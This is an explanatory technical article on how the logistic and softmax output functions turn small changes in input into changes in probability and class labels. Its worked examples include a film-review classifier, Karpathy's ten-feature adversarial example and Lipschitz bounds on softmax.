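# How logistic and softmax output functions can amplify small perturbations near decision boundaries

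## Logits, probabilities and the several meanings of amplification

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers compute raw scores and then use an output function to turn them into probabilities. This function is usually the logistic function, or sigmoid, when there are two classes, and softmax when there are more. With both functions, the same change in score moves a probability a lot when the leading classes are about equally likely, and very little when one class is much more likely than the rest. A small perturbation (a small change to the input) can therefore have a large effect near the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to another. It is harder to say how much of this effect comes from the output function and how much from the steps before and after it, partly because "amplify"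 can mean several different things.

### One film review, from words to a label

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that labels a film review as positive or negative. The review begins by calling the film hokey and the writing second-rate, but ends with the reviewer wanting to get off the couch and dance. The classifier's input is six numbers taken from the text, called features. Each feature has a weight, normally learned in training, that sets how strongly it counts for or against the positive class.

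| Feature | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words from a list of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Number of words from a list of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" (1 if so, 0 if not) | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Number of first- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains an exclamation mark (1 or 0) | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Natural logarithm of the length, 66 words and punctuation marks | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |

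The products add up to 0.733. The classifier adds a constant of 0.1, the bias, and arrives at 0.833. This total is the logit. It could have been any number, positive or negative, so it cannot serve as a probability yet. The logistic function takes care of that:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ(0.833) is 0.70. Since 0.70 is more than 0.5, the classifier labels the review positive.

A score is called a logit when it is read as the natural logarithm of an outcome's odds. If the outcome has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.70 means odds of about 2.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.3 is 0.833.

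A small change could grow at three separate steps, only the second of which belongs to the output function. The weights turn a change in the features into a change in the logit, the logistic function turns that into a change in probability, and the cut-off at 0.5 turns the probability into a label.

### Softmax and temperature

With three or more classes, the classifier computes one logit per class, each with its own weights and bias. The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses an example with a two-by-two-pixel image and three classes, which requires twelve weights and three biases. Every logit depends on every pixel, so changing one pixel generally changes all three logits by different amounts.

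Softmax turns K logits into K probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

A language model is a classifier of this kind. Its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary, and it classifies the text so far by which token should come next. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a pretend vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all", while sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities and so picks "the" about a third of the time.

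Adding the same amount to all four logits would change none of these probabilities, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Softmax therefore depends only on differences between logits. The difference between two classes' logits, called their logit gap, determines the ratio of their probabilities. The logit for "all" is 0.3 higher than the logit for "the", so "all" is e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as probable, whatever the other logits are. With only two classes, softmax is the logistic function applied to the gap. The two-class and many-class cases are closely related, but this does not settle whether they are equally sensitive.

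A program divides all the logits by a number called the temperature, T, before it applies softmax. At T = 1 nothing changes. In the four-word example, T = 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and T = 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while T = 10 gives the four words nearly equal probabilities of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23. The order of the words stays the same throughout.

### Boundaries, near-ties and saturation

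The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie. With two classes, this means a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.5, though Jurafsky and Martin use the term for the 0.5 threshold. In the simplest case, the boundary is a single point. Gelman and Hill's chapter *Logistic regression* models the choice between George Bush and Bill Clinton in the 1992 American presidential election from voters' income, on a scale from 1 to 5. The logit of supporting Bush is −1.40 + 0.33 × income, which is zero at an income of about 4.2. For the film reviews, the boundary is every combination of the six features whose weighted sum plus bias is zero.

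When there are more than two classes, the top two can tie at probabilities below 0.5. Raising the logit of "the" by 0.3 in the four-word example makes it equal to "all", at about 0.40 each, and the other two words share the rest. The gap between the top two logits is also called the margin, and an input with a margin close to zero is a near-tie.

Far from the boundary, a probability can saturate, coming so close to 0 or 1 that it hardly responds to its logit. Saturation can therefore hide large differences between inputs. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two images passed through ResNet-56, an image classifier trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The classifier got the easy image right but ranked the true class of the hard one 27th, yet its top softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.998 respectively.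 The logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which lies close to the largest logit when one class dominates, was 32.49 for the easy image and 14.08 for the hard one. Some of that difference could be a shift common to all the logits, which doesn't affect softmax probabilities. Saturation alone would still hide a good deal, since at a probability of 0.998, lowering the top logit by a whole unit reduces the probability by less than half a percentage point.

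### Measuring the size of a change

To tell whether a change grew, we have to measure its size before and after. For a single logit or probability, the size is the difference between the old and new values. For a list of numbers there are several measures, which Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, treats as members of one family. The three that matter most are the largest single change, the sum of all the changes (ignoring signs), and the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. These can differ greatly for the same change. Brightening each of 100 pixels by 0.1, for example, gives a largest single change of 0.1, a Euclidean length of 1 and a sum of 10. A worst-case perturbation is the change to the input, within a size limit, that does the most damage to the prediction, so it depends on which measure sets the limit.

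Softmax ignores a shift common to all logits, so the Euclidean length of a change in logits can be misleading. Adding 0.1 to each of 10,000 logits is a change of length 10, but it has no effect on the output. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) avoids this problem by using the spread, which is the largest change to any logit minus the smallest (counting decreases as negative). A three-class variant of the review classifier shows why this is a sensible choice. Jurafsky and Martin give an exclamation mark a weight of 3.5 for positive, 3.1 for negative and −5.3 for neutral. Adding an exclamation mark to a review that had none produces a spread of 8.8, mainly because the logit for neutral falls relative to the other two. The gap between positive and negative changes by only 0.4.

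Total variation distance is a natural measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and it equals the most probability that any set of outcomes can gain or lose. When the probability of "the" rose to equal that of "all", "the" gained about 0.07 and the other three words lost the same amount in total, so the total variation distance is about 0.07.

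Gain is the ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. A gain above one means the change grew, but only for the quantities being compared and the way their changes are measured. A function's Lipschitz constant is its largest gain anywhere, for a given measure of distance. For very small changes, the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, determines the gain.

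### Five things that "amplify" can mean

Whether logistic and softmax functions amplify small perturbations depends on which of the following meanings of "amplify" is used. Later sections test each meaning on actual classifiers.

- (a) *The probability moves by more than the logit did.* Adding 0.4 to a logit of 0 takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.60, a move of only 0.10, so here the answer is no.
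- (b) *The probability moves more near the boundary than far from it, for the same change of logit.* Adding 0.4 takes 0.50 to 0.60, but it takes 0.90 only to 0.93.
- (c) *The probability moves by more than the input features did.* If a feature has a weight of 8, raising it by 0.1 can take the logit from −0.4 to 0.4 and the probability from 0.40 to 0.60, which is twice the change in the feature.
- (d) *The chosen class flips.* A logit that slips from 0.004 to −0.004 lowers the probability only from 0.501 to 0.499, but the label changes.
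- (e) *A small probability is multiplied by a large factor.* Adding 5 to the logit takes a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.015, nearly 150 times as much, and the label stays the same.

Amplification in sense (b) does not imply amplification in sense (a). The figures of 0.60 and 0.93 come from Gelman and Hill, who describe changes of logit as compressed at the ends of the probability scale, as they must be for probabilities to stay between 0 and 1. This compares two places on the curve but does not show whether the probability ever changes by more than the logit. Nair proves that at temperature 1 the change in the softmax probabilities is at most half the change in the logits, by any measure in the family. The ordinary logistic function therefore shrinks every change in the logit, but least at the boundary. At a low temperature, the probability can change by more than the logit. At T = 0.1,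 for example, raising one of two tied logits by 0.05 raises its probability by 0.12.

Meaning (c) includes the weights, so the gain depends on the units of the features. Suppose the film reviewer replaces one neutral word with a word from the negative list. The logit falls by 5, from 0.833 to −4.167, and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.70 to 0.015. The feature rose by 1 and the probability fell by 0.68, so the gain is below one despite the large drop in probability. Features are often rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a preparation that Jurafsky and Martin also describe. If the largest count in the data is 20, the same word changes the rescaled feature by 0.05, the weight becomes −100, and the gain is about 14, although the classifier gives the same answers. A gain measured from features to probability therefore means little without knowing how the features were scaled and what counts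 as a small change in them in practice.

A flip of the chosen class, meaning (d), does not require an output function. The logistic function and softmax both preserve order, so a program that took the highest logit and never computed a probability would flip at exactly the same inputs. The flip is abrupt because the program has to choose one class. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* replaces a hard vote among candidates, which jumps at a boundary, with a softmax vote, which changes smoothly. The hard vote is steadier when none of the changes under consideration crosses a boundary, because then it does not change at all. Researchers have worried for over a decade about how small a change can cause a flip. *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014) discusses images whose perceptual difference is immeasurably small but which are put in completely different classes, and points out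 that linear classifiers have the same problem as deep networks.

Under meaning (e), which measures change by the ratio of probabilities, the low end is more sensitive than the region near 0.5. Adding 5 to the logit multiplies a probability of 0.0001 by nearly 150, but it can only about double a probability of 0.5, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If change is measured by the ratio of odds instead, sensitivity is the same everywhere, since adding 0.2 to a logit multiplies the odds by 1.22 whatever the starting point. Gelman and Hill find odds hard to grasp and prefer to report changes on the probability scale, which is reasonable for a single vote or a single review but less so for a rare outcome with many chances to occur. In a million independent draws, raising an outcome's probability from 0.0001 to 0.015 raises its expected count from 100 to 15,000.

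## A ten-feature logistic regression that moves from 5% to 88%

A logistic regression, like the film-review classifier, applies the logistic function to a weighted sum. Andrej Karpathy's blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The classifier has ten features, no bias, and weights that are all 1 or −1. A modest change to each feature moves it from 95% confidence in one class to 88% confidence in the other.

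| Feature | Weight | Original value | Original value × weight | Changed value | Changed value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1 | −4 | −4 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 9 | −1 | 5 | −5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
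| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | **−3** | | **2** |

The original logit is −3, which gives class 1 a probability of 0.047. Karpathy then raises every feature with a positive weight by 0.5 and lowers every feature with a negative weight by 0.5. Each of the ten products of weight and feature rises by 0.5, so the logit rises by 5, to 2, and the probability of class 1 becomes 0.88.

The change is not as small as Karpathy says. The ten features have an average size of 2.3, so 0.5 is about a fifth of a typical feature, and three of the features change by half their size. The example therefore shows how the arithmetic works better than it shows how fragile classifiers are in practice, although much smaller changes can have the same effect when there are thousands of features.

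### How far a limited change can move the logit

Suppose that nobody may change any feature by more than some amount ε. Changing feature i by δ_i moves the logit by w_i δ_i, which is at most ε|w_i|. The whole logit can therefore move by at most

ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|)

and it moves by exactly that much when every feature goes the full distance ε in the direction of its weight's sign. In Karpathy's example the limit is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so no other change of up to 0.5 per feature could have raised the logit further. The logistic function plays no part in this argument beyond the fact that it is increasing, which means that whatever raises the logit most also raises the probability most.

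*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the same idea in an attack called the fast gradient sign method. The attack moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases the classifier's error, based on the slope at the starting point. This is an approximation for a deep network, because the slopes change along the way, but for logistic regression it finds the most damaging change exactly.

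The formula also gives the smallest change that can flip the label. The logit has to rise by more than 3, and the weights add up to 10 in absolute value, so each feature has to move by more than 0.3, the point at which the two classes tie.

The limit on the size of the change can take other forms. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) proves that the worst case always shifts the logit by the limit times the dual norm of the weights, a measure of their size that depends on how the change is measured. The dual norm is the Euclidean length of the weights if the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change, and the largest single weight if it applies to the sum of the changes. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) gives a formula for the change that achieves this shift, whichever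 measure sets the limit.

Because Karpathy's weights are all the same size, the choice of measure makes no difference in his example. The change has a Euclidean length of 1.58 and the weights have a Euclidean length of 3.16, and the product is again 5. When the weights are unequal, the best attack depends on the measure. Against the film-review classifier, an attacker with a limit on the sum of the changes does best by changing only the count of negative words, which has the largest weight, while an attacker with a separate limit on each feature does best by changing all six.

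A change of the same size in a random direction has far less effect. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that noise with an average of zero does not change a weighted sum on average. In the ten-feature example, adding or subtracting 0.5 from each feature at random gives 1,024 equally likely combinations of signs. Only 11 of them flip the label, and another 45 produce a tie. The average logit stays at −3, but the average probability rises from 0.047 to about 0.10. This is because the logistic curve bends upwards below the boundary, so a rise in the logit adds more probability than an equal fall removes. The output function therefore contributes to the change in probability, but its contribution is small compared with the effect of choosing the signs.

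### The slope of the curve and the gain from each feature

How much a small move in the logit changes the probability depends on the slope of the logistic function. Write p for σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that 1 − p = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)). Differentiating gives

σ′(z) = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))² = p(1 − p)

The slope, p(1 − p), equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)². The squared term is zero at p = 1/2 and positive elsewhere, so the slope peaks at 1/4 at the decision boundary and falls equally on both sides. It is 0.045 at Karpathy's starting point and 0.105 at the end point.

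When the logit changes, the probability changes by that amount times the average slope of the curve over the interval. The slope never exceeds 1/4, so the probability always changes by less than a quarter as much as the logit. The ratio is close to a quarter near the boundary and close to zero far from it. The function can therefore have a larger effect near the boundary than elsewhere, which is meaning (b) of "amplify", without ever magnifying a change in the logit, which is meaning (a).

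To get from the logit back to the features, multiply by the weight. The gain from feature i to the probability is

∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) w_i

for small changes. At the starting point, each of the ten features has a gain of 0.045 in one direction or the other, so changing a single feature by 0.1 moves the probability by about half a percentage point. At the boundary the same change would move it by 2.5 points.

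Statisticians use the maximum slope to estimate how much a logistic regression's weight affects the probability. *hierarchical logistic regression is easy in stan* (2015), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, recommends dividing the weight by 4 to approximate this effect when probabilities are not far from 0.5. The genetics blog Getting Genetics Done (2010) describes the result as an upper bound on the effect of a one-unit increase in the predictor.

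The bound can be much larger than the actual effect when the outcome is rare. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) fits a logistic regression to data on 2,861 patients, of whom about 8.5% went to hospital with flu-related illness. Heart disease has a weight of 0.68, so the shortcut gives a maximum increase in risk of 17 percentage points. Averaging p(1 − p) over the patients and multiplying by the weight gives 5.1 points. Most of these patients are on the flat part of the curve, where the model is less sensitive to their features.

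*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) warns that using the slope to interpret a weight works only for small changes. In Karpathy's example, multiplying the starting slope of 0.045 by the logit change of 5 predicts a rise of 23 percentage points, but the actual rise is 83. The slope at the boundary overestimates the rise, predicting an impossible 125 points.

### Following the probability through the boundary

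The failure of the starting slope is easier to see if all ten features move gradually.

| Change to each feature | Logit | Probability of class 1 | Rise since previous row (percentage points) | Odds of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.047 | | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | −2 | 0.119 | 7.2 | 0.135 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0.269 | 15.0 | 0.368 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.500 | 23.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.731 | 23.1 | 2.72 |
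| 0.5 | 2 | 0.881 | 15.0 | 7.39 |

Each step adds exactly 1 to the logit, but the steps just before and just after the decision boundary each raise the probability by more than three times as much as the first step does. The input starts where the logistic curve is fairly flat, crosses the steepest part and stops before the curve flattens out again.

For the same reason, the effects of the ten features do not add up on the probability scale. Changing any one feature alone by 0.5 raises the probability by 2.8 points. Ten such increases would total 28 points, but changing all ten features together raises the probability by 83. *Linear Model and Extensions* makes the general point that two features can interact in their effect on a probability even if the model has no interaction term, because the output function is curved.

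### What five units of logit are worth elsewhere

The same perturbation would move the logit by 5 from any other starting point, because the logit is a weighted sum of the features. The logistic function then determines how much the probability changes.

| Logit before and after | Probability before and after | Rise (percentage points) | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 to −3 | 0.0003 to 0.047 | 4.7 | 141 |
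| −3 to 2 | 0.047 to 0.881 | 83.3 | 19 |
| −2.5 to 2.5 | 0.076 to 0.924 | 84.8 | 12 |
| 2 to 7 | 0.881 to 0.999 | 11.8 | 1.1 |

One row starts at −8 because moving every feature by 0.5 against the sign of its weight takes the logit from −3 to −8. A change of the same size from −3 can therefore raise the probability by 83 points if it moves towards the boundary, or lower it by less than 5 points if it moves away.

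A logit move of 5 raises the probability most when it runs from −2.5 to 2.5. The logistic curve must have the same slope at both ends of the best interval, since otherwise shifting the interval slightly would increase the rise. The slopes are equal when the decision boundary is in the middle. The rise is then σ(2.5) − σ(−2.5) = tanh(5/4) ≈ 0.848, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-curve that runs from −1 to 1. Karpathy's interval is half a unit off center and produces a rise of 83.3 percentage points out of a possible 84.8, so his example is close to the most favorable case for a logit move of this size.

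Measured by the largest change to any feature, the weighted sum turns a change of 0.5 into 5, a gain of 10. The logistic function turns that 5 into a change of 0.83 in the probability, a gain of 0.17. The overall gain is the product, about 1.7, so this example counts as amplification under meaning (c), and all of the magnification comes from the weighted sum. The example doesn't count as amplification under two other measures of the change to the features, because the overall gain is 0.53 using its Euclidean length and 0.17 using the sum of the ten changes.

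The logistic curve makes the same logit move worth 5 points from −8, 83 from −3 and 12 from 2, a difference that gains leave out. The curve doesn't have to be smooth to have this effect. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) replace the logistic function with three straight pieces: 0 for logits below about −2.6, 1 for logits above 2.6, and a straight line in between. They prove that this is the closest such approximation by squared error. With it, the three moves would be worth 0, 88 and 12 points, which is close to their true values. The approximation is less accurate for the centered move, giving 96 points instead of 85.

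Any increasing function that maps an unlimited range of scores to values between 0 and 1 must be nearly flat at both extremes and steeper somewhere in between. The logistic and probit functions are both steepest at a probability of 0.5. The probit function is an S-curve based on the normal distribution, and *Linear Model and Extensions* finds that it is within 0.01 of the logistic function everywhere once the scores are rescaled by a factor of 1.7. The complementary log-log function, another alternative in the same textbook, is steepest at a probability of about 0.63, so a classifier that used it with a cut-off of 0.5 would not be most sensitive at its decision boundary.

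The label flip, meaning (d), depends even less on the curve. Karpathy stresses that linear support vector machines have the same weakness, and they normally classify by the sign of the score without computing a probability. In a similar comparison for ordinary prediction, *Linear Model and Extensions* fits five models with different output functions to 100 simulated data points and applies a cut-off of 0.5 to each. The models assign much the same labels. The logistic model and a plain straight line, which can produce "probabilities" outside the range from 0 to 1, both get 86 of the 100 right.

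### The same move measured in odds

This unevenness disappears on the odds scale, where adding 5 to the logit multiplies the odds by e^5, or about 148, from any starting point. In Karpathy's example, the odds go from about 20 to 1 against class 1 to more than 7 to 1 in favor. Moving the logit from −8 to −3 multiplies the odds by the same factor but adds fewer than 5 percentage points of probability. While the outcome remains rare, its probability grows almost as fast as its odds, in this case by a factor of 141, so the low end is the sensitive one under meaning (e).

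*Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* uses the log odds ratio to compare changes in probability that start from different baselines. This is a sensible measure of how far the score moved, but it is less useful to somebody who has to act on the probability. Dervovic and colleagues describe two people, Alice and Bob, whose predicted risks of a bad outcome are 10% and 25%. A one-unit increase in one feature multiplies the odds by 5 for both of them. Alice's risk rises to about 36% and Bob's to about 62%, so only Bob crosses the 50% threshold into the high-risk group.

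This is hard to see from the weight alone. In a study with 36 participants, Dervovic and colleagues found that skilled people could not reliably work out what small logistic regressions would do, even when they could see the trained weights. They did much better with the three-piece approximation, in which a weight adds the same amount of probability for everyone until the total reaches 0 or 1.

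## Softmax with three classes or a hundred thousand: what carries over from the two-class case

The logistic function is steepest where two classes tie, and its slope there is 1/4. Softmax can be just as steep with a hundred thousand classes, as long as two of them hold nearly all the probability. But if many classes share the probability, a tie for first place can be one of the least sensitive points for any single class. Both results follow because softmax uses the logistic function to compare any two classes, and also to compare any one class with all the others together.

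### Two exact reductions to the logistic function

The logit gap between two classes i and j fixes the ratio of their probabilities, and, as SAS's *Multinomial Logit and Conditional Logit* points out, no third alternative enters into it:

p_i / p_j = e^(z_i − z_j)

So if the outcome is known to be either i or j, the probability that it is i is σ(z_i − z_j), which is the two-class formula. In the earlier example with a vocabulary of four words, "all" leads "the" by 0.3, so when a program samples one of these two words, it is "all" with probability σ(0.3), or 0.57. Adding 99,996 more words to the vocabulary would make both words rarer but leave the 0.57 unchanged.

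According to the statistician Rodríguez, Luce derived this kind of model in 1959 by requiring that the odds between two alternatives not depend on which others are available. Rodríguez shows that this requirement isn't always reasonable with the example of a town where half the people take the train and the rest divide equally between red buses and blue buses. The odds of train to red bus are 2 to 1. If the blue buses stop running and the other two logits stay the same, softmax keeps those odds and gives the train two-thirds of the passengers, although the people who took blue buses would presumably switch to red ones. The independence holds only for fixed logits. A change to a classifier's input usually moves all the logits, so it can still change the odds between two classes.

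The other reduction compares one class with all its rivals. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(z_k) gives

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} e^(z_j − z_k)) = σ(z_k − r_k), where r_k = ln Σ_{j≠k} e^(z_j)

The quantity r_k is the log-sum-exp of the other logits, which is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. It acts as the logit of a single class that replaces all the others. The word "all" has a logit of 1.2 and the other three words have a log-sum-exp of 1.43, so the probability of "all" is σ(1.2 − 1.43), or 0.44. Its logit is higher than that of any other word but lower than the log-sum-exp of the other three.

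If only one logit changes, the probability p of its class follows a logistic curve with slope p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. At that point, the class is as probable as all the others combined. With two classes, this is the decision boundary, but with more classes it is generally a different point from the boundary, where the class ties with the most probable other class.

### How every probability responds to every logit

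To follow a perturbation that moves several logits at once, we need the Jacobian. Its entries are

∂p_i/∂z_i = p_i(1 − p_i) and ∂p_i/∂z_j = −p_i p_j for j ≠ i

In matrix form this is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ contains the product of every pair of probabilities. For the four words it comes to:

| Change in the probability of | per unit of logit for "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
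|---|---|---|---|---|
| "all" (0.44) | 0.247 | −0.146 | −0.065 | −0.036 |
| "the" (0.33) | −0.146 | 0.221 | −0.048 | −0.027 |
| "your" (0.15) | −0.065 | −0.048 | 0.126 | −0.012 |
| "that" (0.08) | −0.036 | −0.027 | −0.012 | 0.074 |

Raising the logit of "the" by 0.1 increases that word's probability by about 2.2 percentage points, about 1.5 of which come from "all". Apart from rounding, the rows and columns all add up to zero, the rows because raising all four logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the columns because the probabilities must still sum to one.

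A web note called *Lipschitzness of the Softmax Function* (2025) writes the same matrix as a sum over pairs of classes. If each logit changes by a small amount u_i, then the pair i and j contributes a transfer of

p_i p_j (u_i − u_j)

from class j to class i. Every pair is a two-class contest of its own, in which the transfer depends on how much the gap changes and on the product of the two probabilities. With only two classes there is one pair, and its product is p(1 − p), the slope of the logistic function.

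Extra classes need not matter, because a small change in the logits moves probability between two classes in proportion to the product of their probabilities. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about five billion pairs, but if two tokens have probabilities of 0.49 each, almost all the movement is between them. Their product is 0.24, while the product for two tokens with probabilities of one in a million is one in a trillion.

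### Ties between two classes and ties among many

Suppose that two classes tie for first place and together hold a probability of m, so that each has m/2. Widen the gap between them by a small amount g, by raising one logit by g/2 and lowering the other by g/2. The direct transfer between them is (m/2) × (m/2) × g. The rising class also gains m(1 − m)g/4 from the remaining classes, and the falling class loses the same amount to them. The remaining classes therefore end up where they started, and in total

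- each of the two tied probabilities moves by m/4 per unit of logit gap, and
- the Euclidean gain is m/2, because the change in the logits has length g/√2 and the change in the probabilities has length √2 × mg/4.

When m is close to 1, each probability changes by almost 1/4 per unit of gap, as in the two-class case. When "the" and "all" are tied in the four-word example, their combined probability is 0.80 and each word's probability changes at a rate of 0.20. For two tokens with probability 0.45 each in a vocabulary of 100,000, the rate is 0.225. The number of classes doesn't appear in the formula, so it matters only if the other classes have a substantial share of the probability.

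The other classes take the largest possible share when all K classes tie. The top two then hold m = 2/K, and the Euclidean gain is 1/K, which is 0.001 for a thousand classes and 0.00001 for a hundred thousand. Almost any small change in the logits then changes the predicted class, but no single probability moves far.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, describe nearly uniform probabilities as a sign that small perturbations can easily flip the prediction, which is correct if the logits are nearly tied. They also show that the Euclidean gain of softmax is at most twice the largest value of p_k(1 − p_k), which is about 2/K when the probabilities are uniform. So the label can be extremely fragile at a point where softmax shrinks changes in the logits by a factor of hundreds. They name the linear layers, which compute weighted sums, as the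 main source of amplification in a deep network.

The figure of 1/K also depends on measuring changes in the logits by their Euclidean length. If 1,000 classes are tied and a perturbation adds 0.05 to 500 of the logits and subtracts 0.05 from the other 500, the probability of each raised class goes only from 0.001 to 0.00105, but their total probability goes from 0.500 to 0.525. Two tied classes would shift by exactly the same amount if the gap between their logits changed by 0.1. Such a perturbation is plausible when the classes form natural groups. In an image classifier, for instance, it might raise the logits of all the dog breeds relative to those of everything else. The sensitivity of a many-way tie therefore depends on whether we measure the probability of a single breed or the total probability of all dog breeds.

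### The boundary and the steepest point move apart

To see where a single class is most sensitive, give it a lead of a over K − 1 equal rivals. The combined logit of the rivals is ln(K − 1) above that of any one of them, so the probability of the leading class is

p = σ(a − ln(K − 1))

The decision boundary is at a = 0, where p = 1/K, but the curve is steepest at a = ln(K − 1), where p = 1/2. The two points coincide only when K = 2.

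| Number of classes | Probability at the boundary | Slope at the boundary | Lead at the steepest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 11.5 |

With 1,000 classes, raising the lead from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0.001 to 0.0027, while raising it from 6.4 to 7.4 increases the probability from 0.38 to 0.62. The second increase is more than a hundred times as large, even though the predicted label does not change anywhere near that range.

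Equally likely competing classes are the extreme case, and trained classifiers often have one or two likely classes and many unlikely ones. If the top two classes tie and have a combined probability of m, one of them needs an additional lead of ln((2 − m)/m) to reach a probability of 1/2. For the four words, this lead is 0.42. It falls to 0.04 if the tied classes hold 0.98 of the probability, even if there are 100,000 others. The distance between the steepest point and the boundary depends on the total probability of the remaining classes, and a large K only makes it possible for that total to be large.

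For the same reason, the margin between the top two logits is a poor guide to how sensitive a probability is. With two classes, a margin of 3 means that the top class has a probability of 0.95. With 999 equal rivals, the same margin gives it only 0.02. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* gives a general guarantee, which at temperature 1 reduces to a probability of at least

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−γ))

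for the top class, where γ is the margin. A margin of 11.5 is therefore always enough for half the probability in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If the other tokens are far enough behind, a margin close to zero is enough.

### Why the largest gain is one half

The exact limit of one half on the gain of softmax is a recent result. Nair lists nine papers from 2017 to 2024 that took the Lipschitz constant to be 1 for Euclidean length, and one that reported 1/4. An upper limit of 1 is valid but twice as large as necessary. For Euclidean length, 1/4 is too small, as the tie between two classes shows.

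The proof, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, starts with changes in which no logit moves by more than ε. Class i gains most if its own logit rises by ε and all the others fall by ε. Its gap to every rival then widens by 2ε, and for small ε its probability rises by

2p_i(1 − p_i)ε

which is at most ε/2. The largest gain for this measure is therefore 1/2. The Jacobian is symmetric, so the same limit applies when we measure both changes by their sum. A standard inequality then extends it to all the measures in between, including Euclidean length.

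The 1/2 for softmax and the 1/4 for the logistic function describe the same sensitivity, measured with respect to different inputs. The logistic function takes the gap between the two logits, while softmax takes the logits themselves. Moving each logit by ε in opposite directions changes the gap by 2ε, so the probability moves by 2ε × 1/4, or ε/2.

For Euclidean length there is a more direct argument, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) builds on a link with variance. Let v be a small change to the logits, with length 1. Multiplying the Jacobian by v on both sides gives

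vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v = Σ p_i v_i² − (Σ p_i v_i)²

This is the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability. Because the matrix is symmetric, the largest variance over all v of length 1 is also the largest Euclidean gain. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared spread, and a change of length 1 has a spread of at most √2, so the gain is at most (√2)²/4 = 1/2. Reaching this limit requires two classes with a probability of exactly 1/2 each. With three or more classes, softmax can only approach it, because softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero. The variance also can't exceed the largest probability, so when two classes tie for first place, no change in the logits has a Euclidean gain above m/2.

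The maximum gain depends on how we measure the changes to the logits and to the probabilities, and *Lipschitzness of the Softmax Function* gives a formula for every combination of measures. If no logit moves by more than ε, the changes to all the probabilities can add up to at most ε, a maximum gain of 1. If the changes to the logits add up to ε, no single probability can move by more than ε/4, a maximum gain of 1/4. Every other combination gives a maximum gain between these two, so at temperature 1 softmax never turns a change in the logits into a larger change in the probabilities under any of these measures. The maximum gain is inversely proportional to temperature for every combination.

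The measure also determines where the gain reaches its limit. Nair shows that the gain is exactly 1/2, measured by either the largest single change or the sum of the changes, when one logit is ln(K − 1) and the rest are zero. One class then has half the probability and the others share the other half equally. With 1,000 classes, the Euclidean gain at this point is only about 0.25, and the margin is 6.9. To flip the label, an attacker would have to close that margin, for example by lowering the leading logit and raising another by about 3.5 each.

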